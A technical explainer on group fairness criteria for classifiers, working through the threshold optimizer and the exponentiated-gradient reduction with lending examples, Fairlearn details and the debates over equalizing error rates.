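# Post-processing and in-processing for group fairness: the threshold optimizer and the exponentiated-gradient reduction

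## Group fairness criteria and sensitive attributes

An automated decision rule satisfies group fairness when some rate, such as the share of people approved, is the same for different groups, for example men and women or people of different races. Banks, employers and courts use classifiers, which are programs that learn from past cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome. A classifier trained for accuracy alone often treats such groups unequally on average. Two standard methods correct for this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the threshold optimizer, which keeps the trained model and changes only the cutoffs that turn its scores into decisions. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, proposed the exponentiated-gradient reduction, which retrains the model under a fairness constraint.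 Both methods need a record of who belongs to which group, so besides accuracy and fairness, there is the question of what the finished model still holds or reveals about people's group membership.

### A lending example

A hypothetical bank has 800 loan applicants, 400 from each of two groups. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, and here it is either 0 or 1. A model trained on past loans uses each applicant's features, such as income, payment history and postcode, to compute a score R, the estimated likelihood that the applicant will repay. The model does not receive A. The bank lends to everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff of 0.5. Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means that the applicant gets the loan.

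Suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.75 and 0.25, and that the scores are calibrated in both groups, so three quarters of the people at 0.75 and one quarter of the people at 0.25 would repay. At the higher score, there are 200 people in Group 0 and 100 in Group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Would repay | 200 | 150 |
| Would default | 200 | 250 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 150 | 75 |
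| Would default and get the loan | 50 | 25 |
| Base rate | 50% | 37.5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10% |

The base rate is the share of a group that would repay, and the selection rate is the share that gets the loan. The true positive rate is the share who get the loan among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is that share among people who would default. A real bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a complete table of this kind is available only in examples and research data. "Positive" here means the outcome the applicant wants, but many lending tutorials label default as the positive class, which swaps the false positive and false negative rates.

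### The three criteria

Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The bank fails demographic parity by 25 percentage points, since it selects 50% of group 0 and 25% of group 1. Practitioners usually allow some slack, either as a maximum gap or as a ratio. Agarwal and colleagues describe demographic parity as a stricter version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The bank fails this rule too, because group 1's rate is half of group 0's. Checking demographic parity doesn't require knowing Y, which is a practical advantage. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that it is widely used, in practice and in legal frameworks, where no true outcomes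 are available.

Ignoring Y is also the weakness that Hardt and colleagues went after. A bank could pick borrowers carefully in group 0 and at random in group 1, and as long as the percentages matched it would pass. Meanwhile a bank with perfect foresight, lending to exactly the people who would repay, would fail, since it would approve 50% of one group and 37.5% of the other. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. Among people who would repay, the approval rate must not depend on the group, and the same goes for people who would default:

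$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

With y = 1 this is equality of true positive rates, and with y = 0 equality of false positive rates. Equal opportunity is the weaker condition that keeps only the first half:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

The bank violates equal opportunity because its true positive rates differ by 25 points between the groups (75% against 50%). It also violates equalized odds, since both this gap and a 15-point gap in false positive rates breach that criterion. Neither gap is visible in overall accuracy, because the bank makes the right decision for 300 of the 400 applicants in each group.

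Satisfying equalized odds does not deliver demographic parity along the way. A group's selection rate is a weighted average of its two error-related rates, with the base rate p as the weight:

$$\text{selection rate} = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

If both groups had the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates would still differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. With group 0's TPR of 75% and FPR of 25%, group 1's selection rate would rise to 43.75%, still below group 0's 50%. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the second case the bank's decisions are unrelated to who repays. The textbook chapter *Classification* proves the same result for scores in general when the outcome is binary. Anyone using either method therefore has to choose a criterion first.

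### Should error rates be equal at all?

That choice is contested, and the table illustrates the main objection to equalizing error rates. The scores mean the same thing in both groups and the bank applied one cutoff to everybody, but the error rates still differ because fewer members of group 1 have high scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, discuss this as infra-marginality. When the distribution of risk differs between groups, accurate decisions produce different error rates. Equalizing the rates means treating people of equal risk differently. To raise group 1's true positive rate to 75% with the same model, the bank would have to lend to about half of that group's 300 low scorers, and three in four of those new borrowers would default, harming themselves as well as the bank. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to use the most accurate risk estimates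 available and a single cutoff. In philosophy, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and criticizes the technical literature for assuming that it tracks something morally important.

The argument for equalized odds concerns who bears the burden of the model's poor predictions. Half of the good borrowers in group 1 are denied loans because the model cannot distinguish them from the bad ones. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts this burden to the lender, who can collect better data, whereas the applicants cannot. *Classification* adds the concern that high error rates tend to fall on groups with a history of disadvantage. The strength of the incentive argument depends on whether lenders would respond by improving their models, which is an empirical question.

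Under the bank's current rule, 75% of approved applicants in each group repay, so an approval means the same in both. Equalizing error rates by imposing group 0's rates on group 1 would lower the repayment share for group 1 to about 64%. When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier can equalize the two error rates and the repayment share at once, except in degenerate cases. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, avoid this conflict by letting people change their behaviour in response to what is at stake, so that base rates converge. The drawback is that the same decision may then carry different rewards or penalties for different groups.

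### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Removing the sensitive attribute from the data does not guarantee group fairness. The bank in the example removed it and still failed all three criteria.

Part of the reason is proxies, which are features or combinations of features that predict the sensitive attribute. Postcode often correlates with race, as Agarwal and colleagues point out for a loan model like this one. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) gives an example from insurance pricing, where address and smoking status may stand in for race. Single features like these are easy to spot, but many weak signals that add up are a harder problem. Suppose men and women are equally numerous and differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. The best possible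 guess of a person's sex from one such feature is right 54% of the time. With a hundred features it is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred about 98%.

With enough features, the deleted sensitive attribute is redundant, and training can produce practically the same function from the remaining features. According to *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, deleting the proxies as well is rarely feasible, partly because nobody can anticipate every combination of features that could act as one. A postcode may also help predict repayment, and the bank would lose that information by deleting it.

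A violation of equalized odds does not prove that the model is using a stand-in for group membership. Hardt and colleagues show this with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the most accurate score combines group membership itself with an innocent feature such as payment history, which looks like profiling. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, wealth differs between groups, and the most accurate score is wealth alone. They prove that scores, outcomes and group membership have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any criterion computed only from those three quantities gives the same result in both. The most accurate score violates equalized odds in each scenario.

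Hardt and colleagues found this pattern in a 2003 sample of 301,536 US credit scores. When a cutoff of 620, common for prime-rate loans, was applied without regard to race, Black people who would not default were much less likely to meet it than white or Asian people who would not default. Deleting a sensitive attribute can even hurt the group it is meant to protect. Women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that leaves out sex overstates the danger women pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin adopted sex-specific risk tools for this reason.

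### Three points of intervention

Achieving fairness in any of the three senses therefore requires a deliberate step. Surveys such as that of Waller and colleagues classify these steps by when they happen. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by reweighting records or by transforming the features until they carry no information about A. In-processing changes how the model is trained. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a finished model.

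The exponentiated-gradient reduction is an in-processing method that trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data and combines them into one randomized classifier, which may make different decisions on the same case, with fixed probabilities. It requires the raw data and control of the training pipeline. The threshold optimizer is a post-processing method that gives each group its own score cutoff, sometimes with randomization. It works on any model that produces scores, including a vendor's model whose workings are undisclosed.

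At decision time, the threshold optimizer needs the applicant's sensitive attribute, A, to pick the cutoff for their group. *Credit Loan Decisions*, a worked example from Fairlearn, a software toolkit that implements both methods, states that the optimizer is unusable without it. The reduction requires A only during training. Its finished classifier runs on the features alone, although a developer may choose to include A among them.

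### Where group membership can sit

Information about group membership can appear in four places in a deployed system, and this last difference concerns only one of them. A system that lacks this information in one place may still contain it in another.

A decision rule's specification shows whether the rule needs the sensitive attribute A as an input. A rule that does not need A may still receive proxies for it.

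Between features and score, a model computes intermediate values, such as the activations in the hidden layers of a neural network. To test whether these values encode the sensitive attribute A, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts A from them, and measures its accuracy on people who were not in its training data. High accuracy means that the values contain information about A in a form that a simple classifier can use, but not that the model's decisions depend on it. Low accuracy doesn't rule out that the values encode A, since a more complex probe might succeed.

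**Scores.** An outsider usually sees only what the model puts out, so the relevant test is an attribute inference attack, an attempt to infer a person's sensitive attribute from the model's output. In the version that Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, study, the attacker can query the model and also holds records of other people whose attribute is known. The attacker trains a second model on those records to map outputs to groups, then applies it to the target. Success is measurable as balanced accuracy, where Â is the attacker's guess:

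$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\hat{A}=0 \mid A=0) + P(\hat{A}=1 \mid A=1)\big]$$

Pure guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because 90% of the people in the census data that Aalmoes and colleagues use are white. An attacker who always answers "white" therefore scores 90% on plain accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy also suits probes.

An attacker who sees only who got a loan has less information about group membership, but often still has some. In the lending example, the best strategy is to guess group 0 for everyone with a loan and group 1 for everyone without one. That is right for 50% of group 0 and 75% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 62.5%.

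Mutual information gives a measure that does not depend on any particular attacker. It is the amount, in bits, by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the attribute and the score, with H standing for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty:

$$I(A;R) = H(A) + H(R) - H(A,R)$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero exactly when they are independent. For the sensitive attribute A and a yes-or-no decision, zero mutual information is the same as demographic parity. The bank's decisions carry about 0.05 bits of information about A, out of a possible 1. Equalized odds does not guarantee independence. With the selection rates of 50% and 43.75% worked out earlier, an attacker can still predict A from the decisions with a balanced accuracy of 53%.

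A decision that depends only on the score cannot contain more information about the sensitive attribute A than the score does, because applying a cutoff can only discard information. With group-specific cutoffs, the decision can contain more, because it depends on A directly as well as through the score.

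## How the threshold optimizer works

The threshold optimizer takes a trained base model and adjusts only its output. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor, Ỹ. Its decision depends only on the model's output R, the person's group A and, if necessary, a random draw. Two loan applicants from the same group with the same score therefore have the same chance of approval, whatever their incomes or payment histories.

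Applying the rule requires only R and A, but to choose it, the developer needs past cases that record R, A and the true outcome Y together, because each group's error rates depend on all three. For a yes-or-no model and two groups, eight counts summarize these cases, so whoever fits the rule doesn't need to see individual records.

Equalized odds alone is easy to satisfy. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant has a true positive rate and a false positive rate of zero in every group. The hard part is finding the derived predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the criterion. The loss ℓ(ŷ, y) is the penalty the developer assigns to deciding ŷ when the truth is y. If every mistake has a penalty of 1 and correct decisions have none, the expected loss is the error rate.

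### Adjusting a yes-or-no model

Suppose first that the base model outputs only a decision Ŷ. Within a group, a derived predictor then has just two settings: the share p₁ of the model's acceptances that it keeps, and the share p₀ of the model's rejections that it overturns. They turn the base model's false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR) into

$$\text{FPR}' = p_1\,\text{FPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{FPR}), \qquad \text{TPR}' = p_1\,\text{TPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

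On a chart with the false positive rate (FPR) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate (TPR) on the vertical axis, keeping every decision gives the base model's point, (FPR, TPR). Rejecting everyone gives (0, 0), accepting everyone gives (1, 1), and reversing every decision gives (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). These four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and a derived predictor can reach exactly the points in it.

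Each group has its own quadrilateral. Equalized odds requires all groups to sit at the same point, which must therefore lie where the quadrilaterals overlap. Two groups make four settings in total, and the rates and the expected loss are both linear in those settings. Finding the best rule is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

$$\min_{\tilde Y}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\tilde Y, Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma_a(\tilde Y)\in P_a \ \text{ for } a=0,1 \quad \text{and} \quad \gamma_0(\tilde Y)=\gamma_1(\tilde Y)$$

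Here γₐ is the point (FPR, TPR) for group a, and Pₐ is that group's quadrilateral. For equal opportunity, the last condition applies only to the true positive rate.

Take a new lending example with 1,500 applicants in each group, half of whom would repay. The base model's rates are (0.2, 0.8) in group 0 and (0.2, 0.6) in group 1. Group 1's quadrilateral lies entirely inside group 0's, so the overlap is group 1's quadrilateral. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best point in it is (0.2, 0.6), where group 1 already is. Group 0 has to move there, which requires

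$$0.2\,p_1 + 0.8\,p_0 = 0.2, \qquad 0.8\,p_1 + 0.2\,p_0 = 0.6$$

The solution is p₁ = 11/15, or 73.3%, and p₀ = 1/15, or 6.7%. The bank had approved 750 people in group 0. It now cancels 200 of those approvals at random and gives loans to 50 of the 750 people it had refused, also chosen at random. On average, the number of good borrowers with a loan falls from 600 to 450. The number of defaulters with a loan stays at 150, but 40 of them are people the bank had previously refused. Decisions for group 1 do not change. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in group 0 and from 75% to 70% overall.

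Equalized odds requires the 50 random loans, even though they look perverse. Cancelling approvals alone would push group 0's false positive rate below group 1's, and the extra loans bring it back up. Under equal opportunity, the bank can cancel a quarter of group 0's approvals without overturning any rejections. Group 0's false positive rate is then 15%, and the bank's overall accuracy is 71.25%.

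### Choosing cutoffs on a score

Most models produce a score, which gives the developer more to work with than a bare decision. Lowering the cutoff t step by step raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and the resulting points form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Hardt and colleagues draw one for each group:

$$C_a(t) = \big(P(R>t \mid A=a, Y=0),\; P(R>t \mid A=a, Y=1)\big)$$

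A single cutoff usually puts groups at different points on their ROC curves. Separate cutoffs let the developer choose a point on each group's curve, but equalized odds requires the same point for all groups. The curves may meet only at their ends, where the bank accepts everybody or nobody, or they may cross at a point that would lead to poor lending decisions.

Randomizing between two cutoffs gets around this. If the bank uses the lower cutoff with a fixed probability and the higher one otherwise, applicants above both cutoffs get the loan, applicants below both do not, and applicants in between get it with that probability. The bank's rates then fall on the straight line between the two cutoffs' points on the group's curve. By varying the cutoffs and the probability, the bank can reach any point in the curve's convex hull, which consists of every point on a straight line between two points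 of the curve.

The common point must lie in every group's hull. For any sensible loss, the best candidates are on the upper left edge of the overlap, and at each false positive rate that edge follows whichever group's curve is lowest. The group for which the model predicts worst therefore limits performance for everyone. If π is the overall base rate and (x, y) the common point, the remaining problem is

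$$\min_{(x,y)\,\in\,\bigcap_a D_a}\ (1-\pi)\,x\,\ell(1,0) + \pi\,(1-y)\,\ell(0,1)$$

where Dₐ is group a's hull and correct decisions cost nothing. Only the position along the edge is left to choose. The loss is convex along it, so a ternary search, which repeatedly discards a third of the remaining range, finds the minimum quickly.

Equal opportunity needs no randomization if the ROC curves are continuous. It requires only that the groups have the same true positive rate, which is the height on the chart, and a continuous curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through every height. Each group therefore has a cutoff that achieves any target rate, and the developer searches over possible targets. A score with only a few distinct values doesn't produce a continuous curve, so the bank with the yes-or-no model had to cancel approvals at random even under equal opportunity.

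### How close the result comes to the best fair classifier

Hardt and colleagues prove that a derived predictor can do as well as a classifier trained with fairness in mind, even though it ignores the applicant's features, provided the score is ideal. The ideal score is the Bayes optimal regressor r*(x, a) = E[Y | X = x, A = a], the true probability of the positive outcome given all of an applicant's features and their group. Proposition 5.2 covers any criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of decision, group and outcome, such as demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. For any such criterion and any loss, some predictor derived from the ideal score and A does at least as well as every other predictor that meets the criterion.

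The proof converts any competing classifier f(X, A) that satisfies the criterion into a rule that uses only the score and the group. For an applicant with score r and group a, the new rule draws the features X′ of a random person with the same score and group, and outputs f(X′, a). The ideal score R captures everything in the features that helps to predict Y, so Y is independent of X given R and A. The new decision therefore has the same joint distribution with the applicant's group and outcome as the original decision, so both rules have the same loss and the same error rates in each group.

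Real scores fall short of the ideal, and Theorem 5.6 limits what this costs. It measures the shortfall by the largest difference, over all groups, outcomes and cutoffs, between the shares of people whom the real score R̂ and the ideal score R* place above the cutoff:

$$d_K(\hat R, R^*) = \max_{a,y}\ \sup_t\ \big|P(\hat R>t \mid A=a,Y=y) - P(R^*>t \mid A=a,Y=y)\big|$$

If no mistake costs more than 1, the best equalized-odds predictor Ŷ derived from the real score satisfies

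$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y,Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*,Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat R,R^*)$$

where Y* is the best equalized-odds predictor of all. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

Replacing the ideal score with the real one shifts each coordinate of a point on a group's ROC curve by at most d_K, so the point moves by at most √2 · d_K. The ideal fair classifier is a single point in the chart, so each group's real hull contains a point within that distance of it. These nearby points may differ between groups, but each hull also contains the straight lines from its own nearby point to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Hardt and colleagues use these lines to find a point that all the hulls share, at most 2 · d_K from the ideal one. The loss changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, which gives the factor 2√2.

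The bound is useful only for very good scores. It allows up to 2.8 percentage points of added error for a shortfall of 0.01, and up to 28 for a shortfall of 0.1. Developers also can't compute d_K, because nobody knows the ideal score. Adjusting a base model afterwards can be suboptimal if the model is far from ideal. The theorem compares the adjusted rule with the best fair classifier, so it doesn't limit how much accuracy the base model loses through the adjustment.

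### What fairness costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues estimated that loss for the US credit scores in which they had found Black borrowers at a disadvantage. The scores run from 300 to 850, and a person counts as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The common cutoff of 620 corresponds to a default rate of 18%. They therefore assumed that the lender breaks even at that rate, so a loan to a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as turning away a good borrower. They divided borrowers into four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) and compared the lender's profit under five rules.

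| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same selection rate | 69.8% |

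Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalized odds costs almost three times as much as equal opportunity because the score predicts default best among white people. Under equal opportunity the lender can still use that advantage, which makes it harder for white defaulters to get a loan than for defaulters from minorities. Equalized odds doesn't allow this, so the lender has to classify every group as poorly as the one that is hardest to predict. The lender also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in all groups find it slightly harder to get a loan. Demographic parity reverses the original disparity and makes loans easier to get for Black non-defaulters than for other non-defaulters.

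The ordering of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages, because the profits come from a formula that counts a default on any account as a loss to this lender. At a score of 620, only about 2% of new loans go bad. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity clearer.

### One correction for two different causes

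The method uses only scores, groups and outcomes, so it cannot take into account why error rates differ between groups. The earlier example, which compared a score based on payment history and group membership with one based on wealth, comes from a proof of this point. In the proof, A and Y take the values −1 and 1.

In the payment-history scenario, group membership is related to repayment, with P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a)). Payment history equals Y plus standard normal noise. The most accurate score R* is payment history plus A.

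In the wealth scenario, repayment depends only on wealth w, with P(Y = 1 | w) = 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). R* is wealth. Within group a, wealth follows a mixture of two bell curves centred on a + 1 and a − 1, with weights 1/(1 + e^(−2a)) and 1/(1 + e^(2a)).

The two scenarios produce the same data. In the payment-history scenario, R* equals a + Y plus noise, so it also centres on a + 1 or a − 1, with the same weights. By Bayes' rule, the probability of repayment at each value of R* is therefore the same in both scenarios. Even a dataset with all the features would not show which scenario is true, because wealth could equal payment history plus group membership in every record.

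The best score that satisfies equalized odds is also the same in both scenarios. It is R* − A, which is equivalent to raising the cutoff by 1 for the group with A = 1 and lowering it by 1 for the other. No randomization is necessary because the two groups' ROC curves have the same shape and reach each point at different cutoffs. In the payment-history scenario, the correction removes a bonus for group membership and leaves a score based on payment history. In the wealth scenario, it holds members of the richer group to a higher standard than equally wealthy people who are just as likely to repay. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination". They recommend using the criterion to find possible problems that need closer study and warn against treating it as proof of fairness or unfairness. Whether the correction is appropriate depends on domain knowledge that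 the joint statistics don't contain.

### The Fairlearn implementation

Most practitioners who try the method will probably use ThresholdOptimizer, a class in Fairlearn. Fairlearn's latest release is v0.14.0 from June 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The user supplies a base model, trained or untrained, and picks a constraint and an objective. The constraint can be demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity or equality of another single error rate. The objective can be accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate). Under any constraint except equalized odds, the user can also choose to maximize a single rate, such as the selection rate.

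Fitting the threshold optimizer requires features, outcomes and the sensitive attribute. Prediction requires the features and the sensitive attribute again, so the tool can't be used where group-specific cutoffs are banned.

To find the cutoffs, the software first scores everybody in the fitting data. According to Fairlearn's user guide, m different score values allow m + 1 different cutoffs. Each lies between two neighbouring scores. In Fairlearn's *WIP*, a discussion of a draft code change, a reviewer gave the example of a cutoff at 0.55 between scores of 0.5 and 0.6. The software calculates the rates that each cutoff produces in each group and mixes cutoffs to reach the rates in between. It then tries a grid of 1,000 values between 0 and 1 for the rate that the groups must share. For each value, it averages the groups' results on the objective, weighted by group size, and it keeps the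 value with the best average. For equalized odds, the grid covers the false positive rate, and the true positive rate at each value comes from the group whose curve is lowest there.

A group whose curve runs above the chosen point has to come down to it. The software does this with a biased coin. With probability p_ignore, it disregards the score and accepts the person with a fixed probability c. Otherwise it applies one of two cutoffs, chosen with probabilities q and 1 − q:

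$$P(\tilde Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = p_{\text{ignore}}\,c + (1-p_{\text{ignore}})\big[q\,\mathbb{1}(r>t_0) + (1-q)\,\mathbb{1}(r>t_1)\big]$$

In the lending example with the yes-or-no model, p_ignore would be 1/3 and c would be 0.2 for group 0. The bank would follow the base model two-thirds of the time and otherwise approve the applicant with 20% probability, which gives the same 73.3% and 6.7% as before. Another software package, error_parity, combines the same elements. Its *Core concepts* documentation describes a mixture of at most two cutoffs, plus a purely random classifier where necessary.

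Fairlearn's guide demonstrates the tool on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital. The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates for men and women. The optimizer uses a cutoff of 0.104 for men in 99.7% of cases. For women, it uses 0.110 about 63% of the time and 0.096 otherwise. Some randomness occurs even under this constraint because a finite dataset produces a curve with gaps.

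Equalized odds by race leads to much more randomness. The rule replaces the score with a random draw for 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of Black patients and 7.1% of white patients, and the draw predicts a return to hospital 51.1% of the time. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score would still have a 23% chance of a positive prediction. According to the guide, such a floor is unacceptable in some applications. Because the draws are random, identical runs can give different output unless the user fixes the random seed.

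Two Fairlearn settings matter when comparing results. Since v0.13, users can allow a small gap between groups instead of requiring exact equality, but not for equalized odds. Until v0.10, the optimizer adjusted the base model's yes-or-no predictions by default, even if the model could produce scores, so experiments that ran an older version with default settings used the cruder form of the method.

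Equality on the fitting data does not guarantee equality on new people. *Fairness-Aware Classification*, an online tutorial, trains a model to predict reoffending from the records of Black and white US defendants that ProPublica journalists collected to examine COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. It measures unfairness by the gap between the groups in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. ThresholdOptimizer almost eliminated this gap on the training data. On other defendants, it reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.08, while accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. The tutorial also raises the cutoff for Black defendants by hand from 0.5 to 0.59 and leaves the cutoff for white defendants unchanged. This reduced the gap to 0.03 with an accuracy of 63%, better than the optimizer on both counts. The result comes from one split of one dataset, but it suggests that the optimizer's added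 complexity can lead it to fit noise.

### The levelling-down objection

In the lending example, equalized odds took loans away from good borrowers in group 0 and did nothing for group 1. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that such harm, which philosophers call levelling down, is rarely justifiable. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can reclassify as high risk the Black patients whose predictions are least certain. This catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has reclassified as many Black patients as it finds acceptable, it can close the gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which leaves more of their cancers undetected and helps no Black patient.

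Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the goal of making a rate equal across two groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Changing uncertain decisions to positive in one group and to negative in the other loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather set a minimum acceptable rate for every group.

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, study the best possible classifiers under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equality of false positive rates. They prove that if the classifier can use the sensitive attribute at decision time, imposing one of these criteria never lowers the rate it equalizes for the disadvantaged group and never raises that rate for the advantaged group. But the share of approved people who turn out to be qualified can fall in the disadvantaged group, which in lending means more defaults and damaged credit records.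 The theorem does not cover equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once.

The strength of the objection depends on how false positives affect people. Under equal opportunity, the bank in the lending example could leave group 0's decisions unchanged and raise group 1's true positive rate to 80% by approving half of that group's rejected applicants at random. Overall accuracy would be 70%, only 1.25 points lower than with the optimal rule. But group 1's false positive rate would triple to 60%, and 300 more of its members would default. A hospital might well accept a similar trade-off, since a false positive there leads to a scan rather than a default.

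Hardt and colleagues answer the worry about degraded performance by arguing that a lender who loses money on poor predictions has a reason to improve them. They advise adjusting a finished model only when better features and more data are no longer an option. In the lending example, if the bank improved its predictions for group 1 to the level of group 0, its overall accuracy would rise from 75% to 80% without a fairness constraint and from 70% to 80% under equalized odds. If group 1 made up only a tenth of applicants, the gain would shrink to one percentage point without a constraint but remain ten points under equalized odds. Equalized odds would therefore give a profit-maximizing bank a reason to improve predictions for a small group it would otherwise neglect. Until the predictions improve, though, the good borrowers who lost their loans bear part of the burden.

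A contrary result comes from an economic model in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* (Fu, Aseri and colleagues, 2022), which compares equal opportunity with a single cutoff when a firm chooses how much to invest in accuracy. The firm's algorithm separates good from bad applicants less well in the protected group. Equal opportunity makes the firm turn away safer applicants from the other group, accept riskier ones from the protected group, or both. Accuracy then earns the firm less, so it invests less. In a risky market, the firm becomes so cautious that it approves fewer applicants from both groups than it would under a single cutoff.

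The same effect could arise in the lending example. Under equalized odds, better predictions for group 0 would earn the bank nothing, since group 1's curve sets the limit. The lender's response depends on whether it can direct its investment to the group it predicts badly. In Fu and colleagues' model, the firm chooses one level of effort for everyone, while the incentive argument assumes that it can target the weaker group. Neither work measures how actual lenders respond.

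## How the exponentiated-gradient reduction works

The exponentiated-gradient reduction trains a classifier many times on the same records, changing how much each record counts from one round to the next. If the classifiers so far approve too many people from one group, approving members of that group is penalized more heavily in the next round. The final model chooses at random among the trained classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues call the method a reduction because it turns accurate classification under a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary classification problems. Any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each record, such as logistic regression or boosted decision trees, can solve these problems without information about the constraint.

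### Fairness as linear constraints

The method handles any criterion that amounts to linear limits on conditional averages, meaning averages over the people who meet some condition. Write h(X) for the decision of classifier h on a person with features X, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The selection rate of group a is then the average of h(X) among people with A = a. Demographic parity requires it to equal the overall selection rate:

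$$\mathbb{E}[h(X) \mid A=a] = \mathbb{E}[h(X)] \quad \text{for every } a$$

Each equality is a pair of inequalities, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low. For two groups with selection rates μ₀ and μ₁ and an overall rate μ₊, this gives

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{M} \begin{pmatrix} \mu_0 \\ \mu_1 \\ \mu_+ \end{pmatrix} \le \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{c}$$

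Replacing the zeros in c with 0.05 lets each group's rate differ from the overall rate by up to 5 percentage points. If there are two groups of equal size, their rates can therefore differ from each other by up to 10 points.

Equalized odds has the same structure, applied separately to people with a positive and a negative true outcome. If μ₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ is the selection rate among members of group a with true outcome y, and μ₍₊,ᵧ₎ is the rate among everyone with that outcome, the criterion is

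$$\mu_{(a,y)} - \mu_{(+,y)} = 0 \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } y$$

Two groups then produce eight inequalities. Equal opportunity keeps the four with y = 1.

Each average may be conditioned on the features, the group and the true outcome, but not on the classifier's decision. This excludes calibration and its counterpart for yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved people repay in every group. That share is an average over approved people, who differ from one classifier to another. Suppose one classifier approves 100 members of a group, of whom 90 (90%) repay, and another approves 300, of whom 150 (50%) repay. If a coin flip decides which classifier to use, the bank approves 200 people on average and 120 of them repay, which is 60% rather than the midpoint of 70%. The algorithm depends on rates averaging correctly across classifiers, as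 selection rates and error rates do.

### Why the method mixes classifiers

Single classifiers are hard to search over because there is usually nothing halfway between two of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore search over randomized classifiers. A randomized classifier Q gives each classifier h a probability Q(h) and draws one of them for every decision. Its error rate and its conditional averages are weighted averages of those of its members:

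$$\text{err}(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\text{err}(h), \qquad \mu(Q) = \sum_h Q(h)\,\mu(h)$$

Both are linear in the probabilities, and any mixture of two lotteries is another lottery. The task

$$\min_Q\ \text{err}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M\mu(Q) \le c$$

is therefore convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall.

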